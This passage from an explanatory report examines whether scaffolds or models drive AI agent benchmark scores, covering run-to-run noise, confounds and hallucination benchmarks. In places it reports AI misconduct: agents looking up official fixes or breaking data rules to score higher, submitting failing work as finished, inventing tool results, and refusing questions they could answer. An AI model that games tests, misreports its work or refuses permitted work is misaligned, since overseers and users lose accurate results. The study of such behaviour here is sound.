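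- **Scaffold:** The scaffolds' averages are each 2 points from 19, which gives 4 × 2² = 16, or about 8%.
- **Interaction:** Adding the two effects predicts 19 + 6 + 2 = 27% for model A in scaffold 1, but the real rate is 30%. All four predictions are wrong by 3 points, which gives 4 × 3² = 36, or about 18%.

An interaction means that the scaffold's effect depends on the model. Here, scaffold 2 lowers model A's rate by 10 points but raises model B's by 2. A company that already uses model B would make its assistant slightly worse by switching to scaffold 2, even though scaffold 2 has the better average.

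Now suppose the company replaces model A with model C:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 16% | 10% | 13% |
| Model B | 12% | 14% | 13% |
| Average | 14% | 12% | 13% |

The squared distances now add up to only 20. The models have the same average, so the model's share is 0%. The scaffold accounts for 4 of the 20, or 20%, and the interaction for 16, or 80%. Model B and both scaffolds have not changed. A variance share therefore describes the particular set of models and scaffolds compared and does not necessarily carry over to other sets.

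The shares can also mislead about the set they do describe. Model B is 4 points better than model C in scaffold 1 and 4 points worse in scaffold 2, so the choice of model matters even though its share is 0%. The interaction's share rose from 18% to 80% while the interaction shrank from 3 points per cell to 2, because the total became much smaller. The original rates are more useful for choosing a system, and a report that gives shares should give the rates too.

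*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. However, opposite effects on different models largely cancel in an average. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

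### Why a rerun is the necessary control

The invented tables show each rate as exact, but an agent's score varies between runs of the same setup. Researchers need to know how much it varies before they attribute a difference in scores to the scaffold. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on 500 programming tasks, using three models, two scaffolds and two settings for each model's temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks the next token. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

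The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points even at a temperature of 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token. Small rounding differences in the hardware and changes in how the server groups requests can change which token it picks. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then tried different solutions. A published gain of 2 or 3 points from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

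This noise matters for the comparison of models B and C. Suppose each of the four rates has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The 2-point difference between the scaffold averages then also has a standard deviation of 2 points, so chance could easily have produced it. The interaction is more convincing but still uncertain. Scaffold 2 lowers model C's rate by 6 points and raises model B's by 2, and this 8-point contrast has a standard deviation of 4 points. With one run per cell, the company couldn't estimate these standard deviations from the table. Four runs per cell would provide an estimate and halve the uncertainty in both comparisons.

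Some scaffold effects are far too large to be noise. These are average pass rates over ten runs from Bjarnason and colleagues, with each model at its recommended temperature:

| | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |

The standard deviations are only 1.0 to 1.5 points. The models look equally good in R2E-Gym, but Devstral solves twice as many tasks in nano-agent. By the same calculation as before, the model accounts for 39% of the variation, the scaffold for 24% and the interaction for 37%. DeepSWE's developers trained it in R2E-Gym, which may partly explain why it does comparatively well there.

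Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, repeated one task many more times. Each agent received a working program that predicts late flights and tried to improve it. The researchers scored the result on a million flights the agent hadn't seen. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They ran each of the six pairings of three scaffolds and two models 52 times.

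The average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, while the standard deviation between runs of a typical pairing was 0.0107. When two scaffolds were compared on the same model using three runs of each, the one with the lower true average scored higher 28% to 44% of the time, compared with the 50% error rate of a coin toss. So three runs, which is more than many studies use, were little better than guessing for differences this small.

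They estimate the number of runs needed for each pairing as 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of 0.0095 with a standard deviation of 0.0107 requires about 20 runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues shows the same pattern, since detecting a 2-point gain on their benchmark takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

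With enough runs, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could also measure an interaction between model and scaffold. Switching to a larger model of the same family improved the score by 0.0152 in the pi scaffold and by 0.0055 in OpenCode. The difference between those gains was 3.3 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But when they scored the same programs on flights from a later year, they could no longer distinguish pi's gain from the others. Checking whether an effect holds beyond one dataset therefore requires new data as well as reruns.

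Reruns should also alternate between the systems under comparison, because a model provider can change the model or its servers without changing the model's name. If a researcher runs scaffold 1 on Monday and scaffold 2 on Tuesday, a provider's change between the runs will look like an effect of the scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares every scaffold swap with a rerun.

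None of these studies measured the share of claims that were unsupported. That share could vary less between runs than a pass rate does, because each answer contains many claims. It could also vary more, because one bad search can leave all of an answer's claims unsupported. Anyone comparing these shares would need to measure the variation directly.

### Other differences that look like scaffold effects

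Reruns don't correct an unequal comparison, because the same inequality affects every run. Tools often cause the inequality. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that model providers accept different formats for describing a tool, so a researcher may have to rewrite the description for each model. Some scaffolds will also run a tool call that contains a small mistake, such as an extra comma, while others will reject it. The live web changes too, so two models that search on different days may read different pages.

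Zhu and colleagues want researchers to hold all of this constant when they compare models. That would remove many accidental differences, but the result would still depend on the scaffold. A researcher who used only R2E-Gym would conclude that DeepSWE and Devstral are equally good. Testing each model in at least two scaffolds is a better safeguard, though it doubles the cost.

A scaffold may also connect badly to the benchmark. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, tested the general-purpose agent OpenClaw on 350 software repairs, using the model GLM 5.1 throughout. The benchmark accepts only a patch, a file that lists the exact lines to change. With a minimal adapter, the model had to write the patch as text in its final message. With the full adapter, it edited the files and ordinary software produced the patch. OpenClaw solved 19.3% of the tasks with the minimal adapter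 and 71.2% with the full one, averaged over three runs. (An earlier version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%.)

Most of the difference came from formatting. With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of the patches couldn't be applied, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line break. Assuming every task produced a patch, about 62% of the patches that applied solved the problem, which is much closer to 71.2%. The adapters also differed in other ways, including their prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that the patch format caused the whole gain. But someone who saw only the 19.3% might have concluded that OpenClaw, or GLM 5.1, was bad at programming.

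Models can also differ in how often they find answers they weren't meant to see. Zheng, Han and colleagues found that some of the test environments still contained the project's later history, including the official fixes. They removed this history and retested eight models in OpenClaw. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. With one run each, the smallest of these drops could be noise. In the flight experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data the program could use, including the seven runs with the highest scores.

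A scaffold that changes the question is the hardest confound to notice. One of Gringras's scaffolds, called map-reduce, splits a task into parts, sends each part to a separate model call and has a final call combine the answers. The test questions were multiple-choice, but the splitting step usually left out the options. The separate calls then answered an open question, and the final call had to match their answers to options those calls had not received. Map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), but because the scaffold often changed the question, this drop is not clear evidence that delegation makes models less safe.

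The format of a question can change a model's score even without a scaffold. When Gringras gave models the same questions without options, scores rose by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 on sycophancy, but fell by 9.2 on a test of general knowledge. Software scored the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones, so the different scoring methods may explain part of these gaps. Gringras also tested a scaffold that sent the complete question to three calls and combined their answers, which hardly changed the scores. On multiple-choice questions, models gave 772 acceptable answers out of 1,100 both with and without this scaffold, and on open questions they gave 837 with it and 843 without it.

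The open format alone does not explain the 7.3-point drop, because removing the options raised scores on bias and sycophancy. The final call may have matched some good answers to the wrong option. Whether or not it did, the drop is specific to this version of map-reduce and is poor evidence about delegation in general.

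## What comparisons of models and scaffolds have found

Three large comparisons from 2026 disagree less than their results suggest about how much the scaffold matters, because they compared different kinds of scaffold on different tasks, with models that were sometimes close in ability and sometimes far apart. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, changed one model's accuracy by 28 percentage points by changing its scaffold. Liu and Han found that switching scaffolds usually altered no more results than rerunning the same one. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, attributed 41.4% of the variation they could explain to the model's reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold.

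### Large gaps on general questions

GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that call for web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, and gave each combination of model and scaffold three attempts at every question. There were three scaffolds:

- **ReAct:** one agent alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- **Planner-actor-rater:** a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back.
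- **Planner-executor:** the model writes a plan without tools, and a fresh prompt then carries out the plan with tools.

The table shows accuracy on the harder questions. It leaves out runs that ended because of a fault in Anthropic's service.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
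| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The 28-point gap between Opus's first two scores depends heavily on the missing runs. When a page fetch failed, Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the connecting software didn't recognise, and the run ended. This happened in 96 of Opus's 516 runs with the two planning scaffolds and in none of its ReAct runs. If those runs count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points. Starace treats 28 points as the corrected figure, but the fault tended to occur after the scaffold had trimmed old web addresses from the context. It therefore probably affected long runs on hard questions most often, and leaving those runs out inflates the planning scaffolds' scores. The real gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

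A bigger problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace had intended to give all three the same tools, and acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of planning with the effect of the tools. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls, while the planning scaffolds averaged about 9 and 6. That could mean planning makes an agent more efficient, or just that a browser takes more calls than a search tool.

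The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so tools cannot explain any difference between their scores. Haiku scored 26 points higher in the scaffold with the rater, Gemini scored 11 points higher in the one without it, and Opus did about equally well in both.

Starace predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffolds. With the tools held constant, three models fit this prediction, with gaps of 26 points for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Gemini's gap of 11 points doesn't fit, so the pattern may not hold outside one company's models. Starace concluded that the prediction failed on the harder questions because Opus had the largest gap of all, but that gap is between ReAct and a planning scaffold, a comparison that didn't hold the tools constant.

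The 6-point gap between the best and worst of GPT-5.5's three scores is weak evidence of any scaffold effect, because chance alone would produce a gap even if the scaffolds were equally good. When Starace compared the scaffolds in pairs, every difference was consistent with zero.

To save money, Starace also ran every model with extended reasoning switched off. A separate planning step may add less to a model that already reasons at length before it acts.

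### Small gaps in programming

Liu and Han compared three scaffolds that programmers already use. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and OpenCode, which is open source, have separate tools for reading, editing and searching files, and both compact the context when it gets long. mini-SWE-agent has only a command-line tool and no compaction. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs. Seven models attempted the 45 hardest, which would take a person at least an hour, and four of the models also attempted 447 others.

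The agents had no internet access. In early runs with access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the official repair in 312 of 439 attempts, while agents using Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Liu and Han discarded those runs. If they had kept them, part of the difference between models would have come from how often each model copied the answer.

No scaffold was consistently best. On the hard tasks, each scaffold scored highest with two of the seven models, and two scaffolds tied for first with the remaining model. The scaffolds' average scores across all seven models differed by at most 1.5 points. On the larger set, 8 of the 12 comparisons were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points.

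The comparison with reruns is more informative. For each pair of runs on the hard tasks, Liu and Han counted the tasks that only one run solved. They also scored how similar the sets of files the two runs edited were, with 1 meaning identical.

| What changed between the runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) | Similarity of edited files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 0.80 |
| The scaffold | 13% | 0.79 |
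| The model | 26% | 0.74 |

Results from two runs in different scaffolds differed no more often than results from two runs with an identical setup, so the scaffold usually added little to the variation due to chance. There was also no sign that any scaffold reliably solved its own set of tasks. For the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which only one of two scaffolds solved a task in the first run and only one solved it in the second. The same scaffold solved the task both times in 5 of these cases, and the other scaffold solved it the second time in the remaining 7.

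These results don't rule out moderate effects on a single model. Two runs typically disagree on about 6 of the 45 hard tasks, and only those 6 can show a difference between scaffolds. Even if the same scaffold did better on all 6, the result would barely be significant, so the experiment would miss a real 13-point difference about half the time. With the larger set, it would detect a 5-point difference about four times in five.

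A single run can also suggest an effect that isn't there. In its first run on the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had almost the same success rate in all three scaffolds. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference for that run alone. Over both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

### Two pairings that stood out

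Some pairings of model and scaffold differed by more. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 70.1% of the larger set, compared with 78.2% for Claude Code and 79.3% for mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han think OpenCode scored lower partly because some of the model's responses reached the limit on output length. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when this happened, which it did in 52 attempts. OpenCode doesn't do that, so 34 of its attempts ended with an incomplete response, and 33 of those failed.

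To test this explanation, they reran 73 tasks on which OpenCode had reached the limit, twice with the old limit and twice with a higher one. OpenCode succeeded in 86 of 146 attempts with the old limit and 99 with the higher one, a gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.076). The gain is 6 or 7 tasks per run, or about 1.5 points on the whole set. The limit therefore probably explains only part of the deficit of 8 to 9 points. However, the test could miss some of the limit's effect, because other tasks might reach it in a new run.

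DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs with OpenCode, and 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent, a difference of 14 percentage points. This is probably an overestimate, because it is the largest of 21 differences on the hard tasks (seven models, each with three pairs of scaffolds). On the larger set, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart.

The scaffolds differed more in cost. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every call, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

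### Averages that hide opposite effects

Other comparisons in programming also find small average differences. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested the common belief that a model works best in its own developer's scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted 80 private programming tasks twice in its developer's scaffold and twice in a neutral one called deepagents. Opus solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents.

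The result for Opus looks very different when the tasks are separated by type:

| Tasks for Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's scaffold | deepagents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 repairs to existing software | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 points |
| 19 programming contest problems | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 points |
| All 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points |

A company would have found Anthropic's scaffold far better if it had tested only on contest problems, but worse if it had tested only on repairs. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the pattern. The sample was also unusual, because 24 of the 80 tasks were included because the two developers' systems had produced different results on them. The 20-minute time limit may also explain the pattern, since Opus reached it in 32 of 160 runs with deepagents but in only one run with Anthropic's scaffold.

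Liu and Han also summarise two comparisons that used mostly single runs. Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks and found that the same model's score differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. In *Agents' Last Exam*, one model's scores in five scaffolds were within 4.9 points of one another, while the scores of twelve models in one scaffold were spread over 16.8 points. That suggests the model matters more, but twelve scores will usually have a wider range than five, even if the two sets are equally variable.

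### Where the 1.5% comes from

Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents eight kinds of scientific work, such as identifying metal ions by adding reagents to a solution, working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, and operating an atomic force microscope. In more than 25,000 runs, they tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds. These were ReAct, in which the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as one piece of text, and structured tool-calling, in which the model's interface returns each tool call in separate fields. Both scaffolds had the same tools, which avoids the main problem with the GAIA comparison.

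To separate the causes of agents' success, one study first estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability from its answers to quiz questions about each subject. It then built a statistical model that predicts an agent's success rate from those estimates, the task, the scaffold and the level of detail in the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, the subject and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

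Their published scores cover 17 sets of tasks. Averaging these, with equal weight for each set, gives the following:

| Model | ReAct | Structured tool-calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

Structured tool-calling raised GPT-OSS-120B's average by 28 points over ReAct, but the other two models did slightly worse with it. On tasks that involved building a model of a catalyst's surface, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0 with ReAct and a perfect 1 with structured tool-calling. Ríos-García and colleagues tried eight versions of their statistical model. One let the scaffold's effect vary by subject and another let it vary with the breadth of the task, but none let it vary by language model. The 1.5% therefore averages GPT-OSS-120B's large gain with the other two models' slight losses.

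Formatting probably explains much of GPT-OSS-120B's gain. About 41% of its traces contained a malformed response, such as a missing closing tag in ReAct, compared with 0.5% of Claude's. Neither scaffold tried to repair these errors. Adapters also changed OpenClaw's score greatly, so a low score can reflect a poor connection between model and scaffold more than a lack of ability.

The choice of models and scaffolds also made it more likely that the model would appear to have a large effect. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and scored zero or close to it on many of the tasks, so the models were very far apart in capability. Both scaffolds were simple, with no planner, checker or memory beyond the conversation. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that their scores show only what minimal scaffolds achieve, but they also conclude that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning, which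 tests of two simple scaffolds can't establish.

Better evidence for that conclusion comes from another experiment, in which an agent started partway through a successful earlier run. On routine work such as building a prediction model, one or two correct steps were enough to raise the success rate. On problems where the agent had to form and test hypotheses, only a nearly complete solution helped. A scaffold that helps an agent get its first steps right would therefore do little for problems that require testing hypotheses.

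### Why the results differ

Which factor seems to matter most depends heavily on which models are compared. In a standard variance decomposition of the GAIA table above, the choice of model accounts for about 75% of the variation, and the scaffold and the interaction account for about 13% each. Without Haiku, the weakest model, the model's share falls to 24% and the scaffold's rises to 54%. The shares also depend on how runs that ended in a fault on Anthropic's side are scored. If those runs count as failures, the model's share is about 75% even without Haiku.

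When the scaffold stays the same, the choice of model can matter a great deal or very little, depending on which models are compared. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran ten models in mini-SWE-agent on 280 chains of 20 programming requests, where each request builds on the code left by the one before. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.7% of the chains and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39.2%, but five of the ten models completed between 50% and 54%.

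The tools and information a scaffold gives the model also matter. All three programming scaffolds let a model run commands, so a capable model can often make up for a missing tool. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the command line in another. Claude Opus 5 solved almost the same number of hard tasks each time. A model can't make up for missing information in the same way. If a scaffold cuts off the pharmacist's dosing table, for example, changing the scaffold could matter more than changing the model.

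Differences between scaffolds may also be unusually small in programming because an agent can run its code in any of them and see whether it fails. An agent can't test a GAIA answer or a drug dose this way, so a scaffold that adds a check might make more difference there. Liu and Han found small differences outside software repair, but only with one model. The scaffolds scored within 2 points of one another on 400 spreadsheet tasks, and their ranking on data analysis changed between runs.

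Random variation between runs explains some of the smaller disagreements but not the largest ones. A difference of 5 points from single runs on 50 tasks could easily be due to chance. Chance can't explain the GAIA result for Opus, which comes from more than 200 runs in each scaffold. Even the smaller estimate of that difference, 14 points, is well outside the margin of error.

### The case for the model

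Some results support the view that the model matters most. Scaffolds can't close a large gap in ability. On the harder GAIA questions, Haiku scored lower in its best scaffold (50.7%) than every other model did in its worst. On the hard programming tasks, changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the scaffold did. A better model also tends to help in most scaffolds, whereas a scaffold that helps one model may harm another.

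There is evidence that work on scaffolds often achieves little. Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) of 35 consecutive releases of one programming scaffold. With the model held fixed, success did not improve significantly across the releases, but token use nearly doubled.

This argument's weakness is that it relies on scaffolds that already work. Developers would not leave GPT-OSS-120B in a scaffold where it scored 4% if they knew it would score 32% in another. Once they have fixed faults of that size, the remaining scaffolds will look alike.

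### The case for the scaffold

One argument for the importance of the scaffold is that most companies choose among a few strong models with similar scores, and the scaffold can easily reverse their order. On the harder GAIA questions, Opus 4.7 was 14 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro in ReAct but 9 points ahead in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. Anyone who tested the two models in only one of these scaffolds would have seen a clear ranking, but it might have been wrong for their own product.

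A single model's score can also depend heavily on how much effort goes into getting the best out of it. Starace cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little such effort and 62.2% with much more. Newer models may need less help.

A scaffold can supply an ability that the model lacks. In one of Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, the agent learned from an outside check when a request had failed and got one attempt at a repair. This raised the average share of chains completed from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. The models couldn't do this checking themselves. When asked whether finished code was correct, they were right only 53% of the time. However, the outside check relied on hidden tests, which most real projects don't have.

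The model probably matters more than the scaffold when the models differ widely in ability and every scaffold gives them the information they need. The scaffold matters more when the models are close in ability, or when one scaffold loses information, breaks the format of tool calls or omits a check that another provides.

### Success and unsupported claims

Most of these studies measure whether the agent completed a task, which is only indirectly related to whether it made things up. Cuadron and Gupta come somewhat closer to measuring the latter. Depending on the model, the agent's work failed hidden tests on 16% to 34% of requests, usually after the agent had submitted it as finished. Submitting failed work as finished is a false report about that work, but the main experiment used only one scaffold.

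Ríos-García and colleagues examined how agents treat evidence and found that in 68% of traces, an agent obtained a result and then didn't use it. One agent received a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, but guessed structures one at a time without consulting the list. Another noticed that its proposed molecule should have six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three, and submitted it anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the tested models, labelled the traces, but its labels agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample. The 68% figure covers only ReAct traces, so it doesn't show whether the other scaffold would have done better.

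A separate analysis does allow that comparison. Two experts labelled the steps in 773 traces by hand. One label, "hallucination", meant that the agent asserted something fabricated or unjustified. The table shows how many times they applied this label.

| Model | ReAct | Structured tool-calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 139 | 28 |

Switching from ReAct to structured tool-calling barely changed Claude's hallucination count but cut GPT-4o's by 80%. GPT-4o had far more hallucinations than Claude in ReAct but fewer in structured tool-calling. By the usual calculation, the model accounts for 15% of the variation in these four counts, the scaffold for 46% and the interaction between them for 39%. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the model mattered more than the scaffold for most of their labels, but the scaffold mattered more for these counts.

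The counts aren't rates, so a model with longer traces would have had more chances to hallucinate. Trace length doesn't seem to explain the drop, though, because the experts gave GPT-4o about the same total number of labels in each scaffold. A possible explanation is that ReAct puts everything in one piece of text, which makes it easy for a model to continue past its tool call and write the tool's result itself. GPT-4o also produced more incoherent and malformed output in ReAct, so the fabrications may be part of a wider difficulty with the format. Only one expert labelled each trace. A newer model might also behave more like Claude.

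GPT-4o's average success rate was similar in the two scaffolds, at 22% in ReAct and 20% with structured tool-calling, even though it made far fewer things up in one of them. A developer who compared only success rates would have seen no reason to prefer that scaffold.

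## Whether more capable models make fewer of these errors

GPT-4o made up far fewer things in one scaffold than in another, but its success rate hardly changed, so a higher success rate doesn't by itself mean fewer unsupported statements. It helps to measure three things separately: how much a model knows, how often it answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, and how consistently it succeeds on repeated attempts at the same task. Newer and larger models know much more. How often they guess depends more on which company made them and how they were trained than on their size, and consistency has improved only slowly.

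### Knowledge and guessing

The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures both knowledge and guessing. Its original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each question has a short, exact answer, and the model can't search. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the correct answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partially correct.

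The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The hallucination rate, as before, counts only the questions the model did not answer correctly.

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.2 first on version 1.1 for both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The 12-point gap between these figures is the share of questions it got wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it got wrong out of those it didn't answer correctly, was therefore about 57%. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%. The next lowest rate after Google's models was 8%, from LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about a thousandth as many as the largest open models.

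A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't show that a model knows much. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical small model that has LFM3's hallucination rate and answers 5% of the questions correctly.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented small model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 5% |
| Wrong | 12% | 7.6% |
| Partial or no answer | 9% | 87.4% |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 8% |
| Correct share of all right or wrong answers | 87% | 40% |

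The small model gives fewer wrong answers and has a much lower hallucination rate, but most of the answers it does give are wrong. The last row matters most to a pharmacist deciding whether to trust the dose on the screen.

### What has changed between releases

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The table shows some leading models' results on that original version. The figures for Gemini come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and those for Fable 5.1 from a later leaderboard by Artificial Analysis. Some entries follow from the published scores by subtraction.

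| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than Opus 4.1 because it knew more, even though it guessed more. If Fable 5.1 had hallucinated at Opus 4.1's rate, it would have been wrong on about 16% of the questions instead of 24%.

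Scores on version 1.1 aren't directly comparable with earlier ones, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Removing them lowered most models' net scores, so it can't explain the rise from 43 for Fable 5.1 to 67 for Fable 5.2. It also can't explain much of the fall in Google's hallucination rate, from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, because models mostly got the easy questions right and the hallucination rate excludes correct answers. Within about a year, a company can evidently change how readily its models guess.

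### What size does

Larger models know more because they have more room to store facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year an institution was founded. A model may be able to narrow it down to about 500 plausible years, but picking the right one takes about 9 bits of information that reasoning cannot supply. Earlier research estimates that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

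Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models on them. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Newer models were not significantly more accurate than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning. A small current model may therefore be good at interpreting a guideline but still need a search tool to find out what it recommends.

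Model size had much less to do with guessing than with accuracy. On the three most obscure levels, Li calculated what share of wrong answers and refusals were wrong answers. That share was 89% to 97% for Google's smaller Gemma models and averaged 11% for Claude models. At OpenAI it was 98% to 99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, but 3% to 4% for the small GPT-5 models. Artificial Analysis also found that accuracy correlated strongly with size but hallucination rate did not, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

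Models can also refuse questions they could have answered correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 72.6% of Li's questions correctly, while its successor, Sonnet 4, answered only 51.1%. At one of the harder levels, the refusal rate rose from 15% to 85%. Li thinks Sonnet 4 could probably still have answered many of the questions it refused, which is plausible but hard to prove. If so, the refusals prevented some correct answers as well as wrong ones.

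### Evidence that larger models hallucinate less

HalluHard seems to contradict this, because Fan and colleagues found lower rates in the larger models of two families. These are the results without web search, from the smallest model in each family to the largest:

| Subject | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
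| Law | 77.3% | 63.5% | 52.8% | 67.1% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| Research | 96.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Medical guidelines | 95.3% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| Programming | 71.0% | 54.7% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 37.2% | 25.7% |
| Average | 85.1% | 75.9% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 65.6% | 60.0% |

Much of the conflict comes from the benchmarks using different denominators. HalluHard divides unsupported claims by all the claims it checks, so a model that knows more gets a lower rate even if it guesses just as readily when it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience leaves correctly answered questions out of the denominator, so knowing more doesn't lower the rate in the same way.

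Error rates also depend on the form of the answer. GPT-5-nano almost always declined Li's obscure questions when it lacked the answer, yet 85% of its output on HalluHard was unsupported. Fan and colleagues found that models abstain far more on short questions than in long, open-ended answers. Agents often write reports, and a model that declines short questions it can't answer may still fill those reports with invented details.

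The gains from size were also uneven, large in law and programming but small in research and medicine, where the questions often depend on details in a single document. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found uneven gains too. Small models failed to recognise the subject of a question about 55% of the time and larger commercial ones about 12%, but errors of detail fell much less. About 40% of the larger models' responses still contained one false fact.

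Larger models can also be poor at recognising that something doesn't exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked models for code that couldn't work, either because the task was theoretically impossible or because it relied on something with a plausible name that didn't exist. From the smallest group of models to the largest, the failure rate fell from 84% to 32% on impossible tasks, but only from 88% to 61% on invented names. The largest models still fabricated an answer for 85% of the prompts about invented JavaScript and Rust packages. A model can often work out by reasoning that a task is impossible, but it needs to search to find out whether a package with a certain name has been published.

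In *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of questions about invented concepts, larger Qwen 3 models were generally better at abstaining, up to 14 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter version did much worse, as did the largest Llama 3 model.

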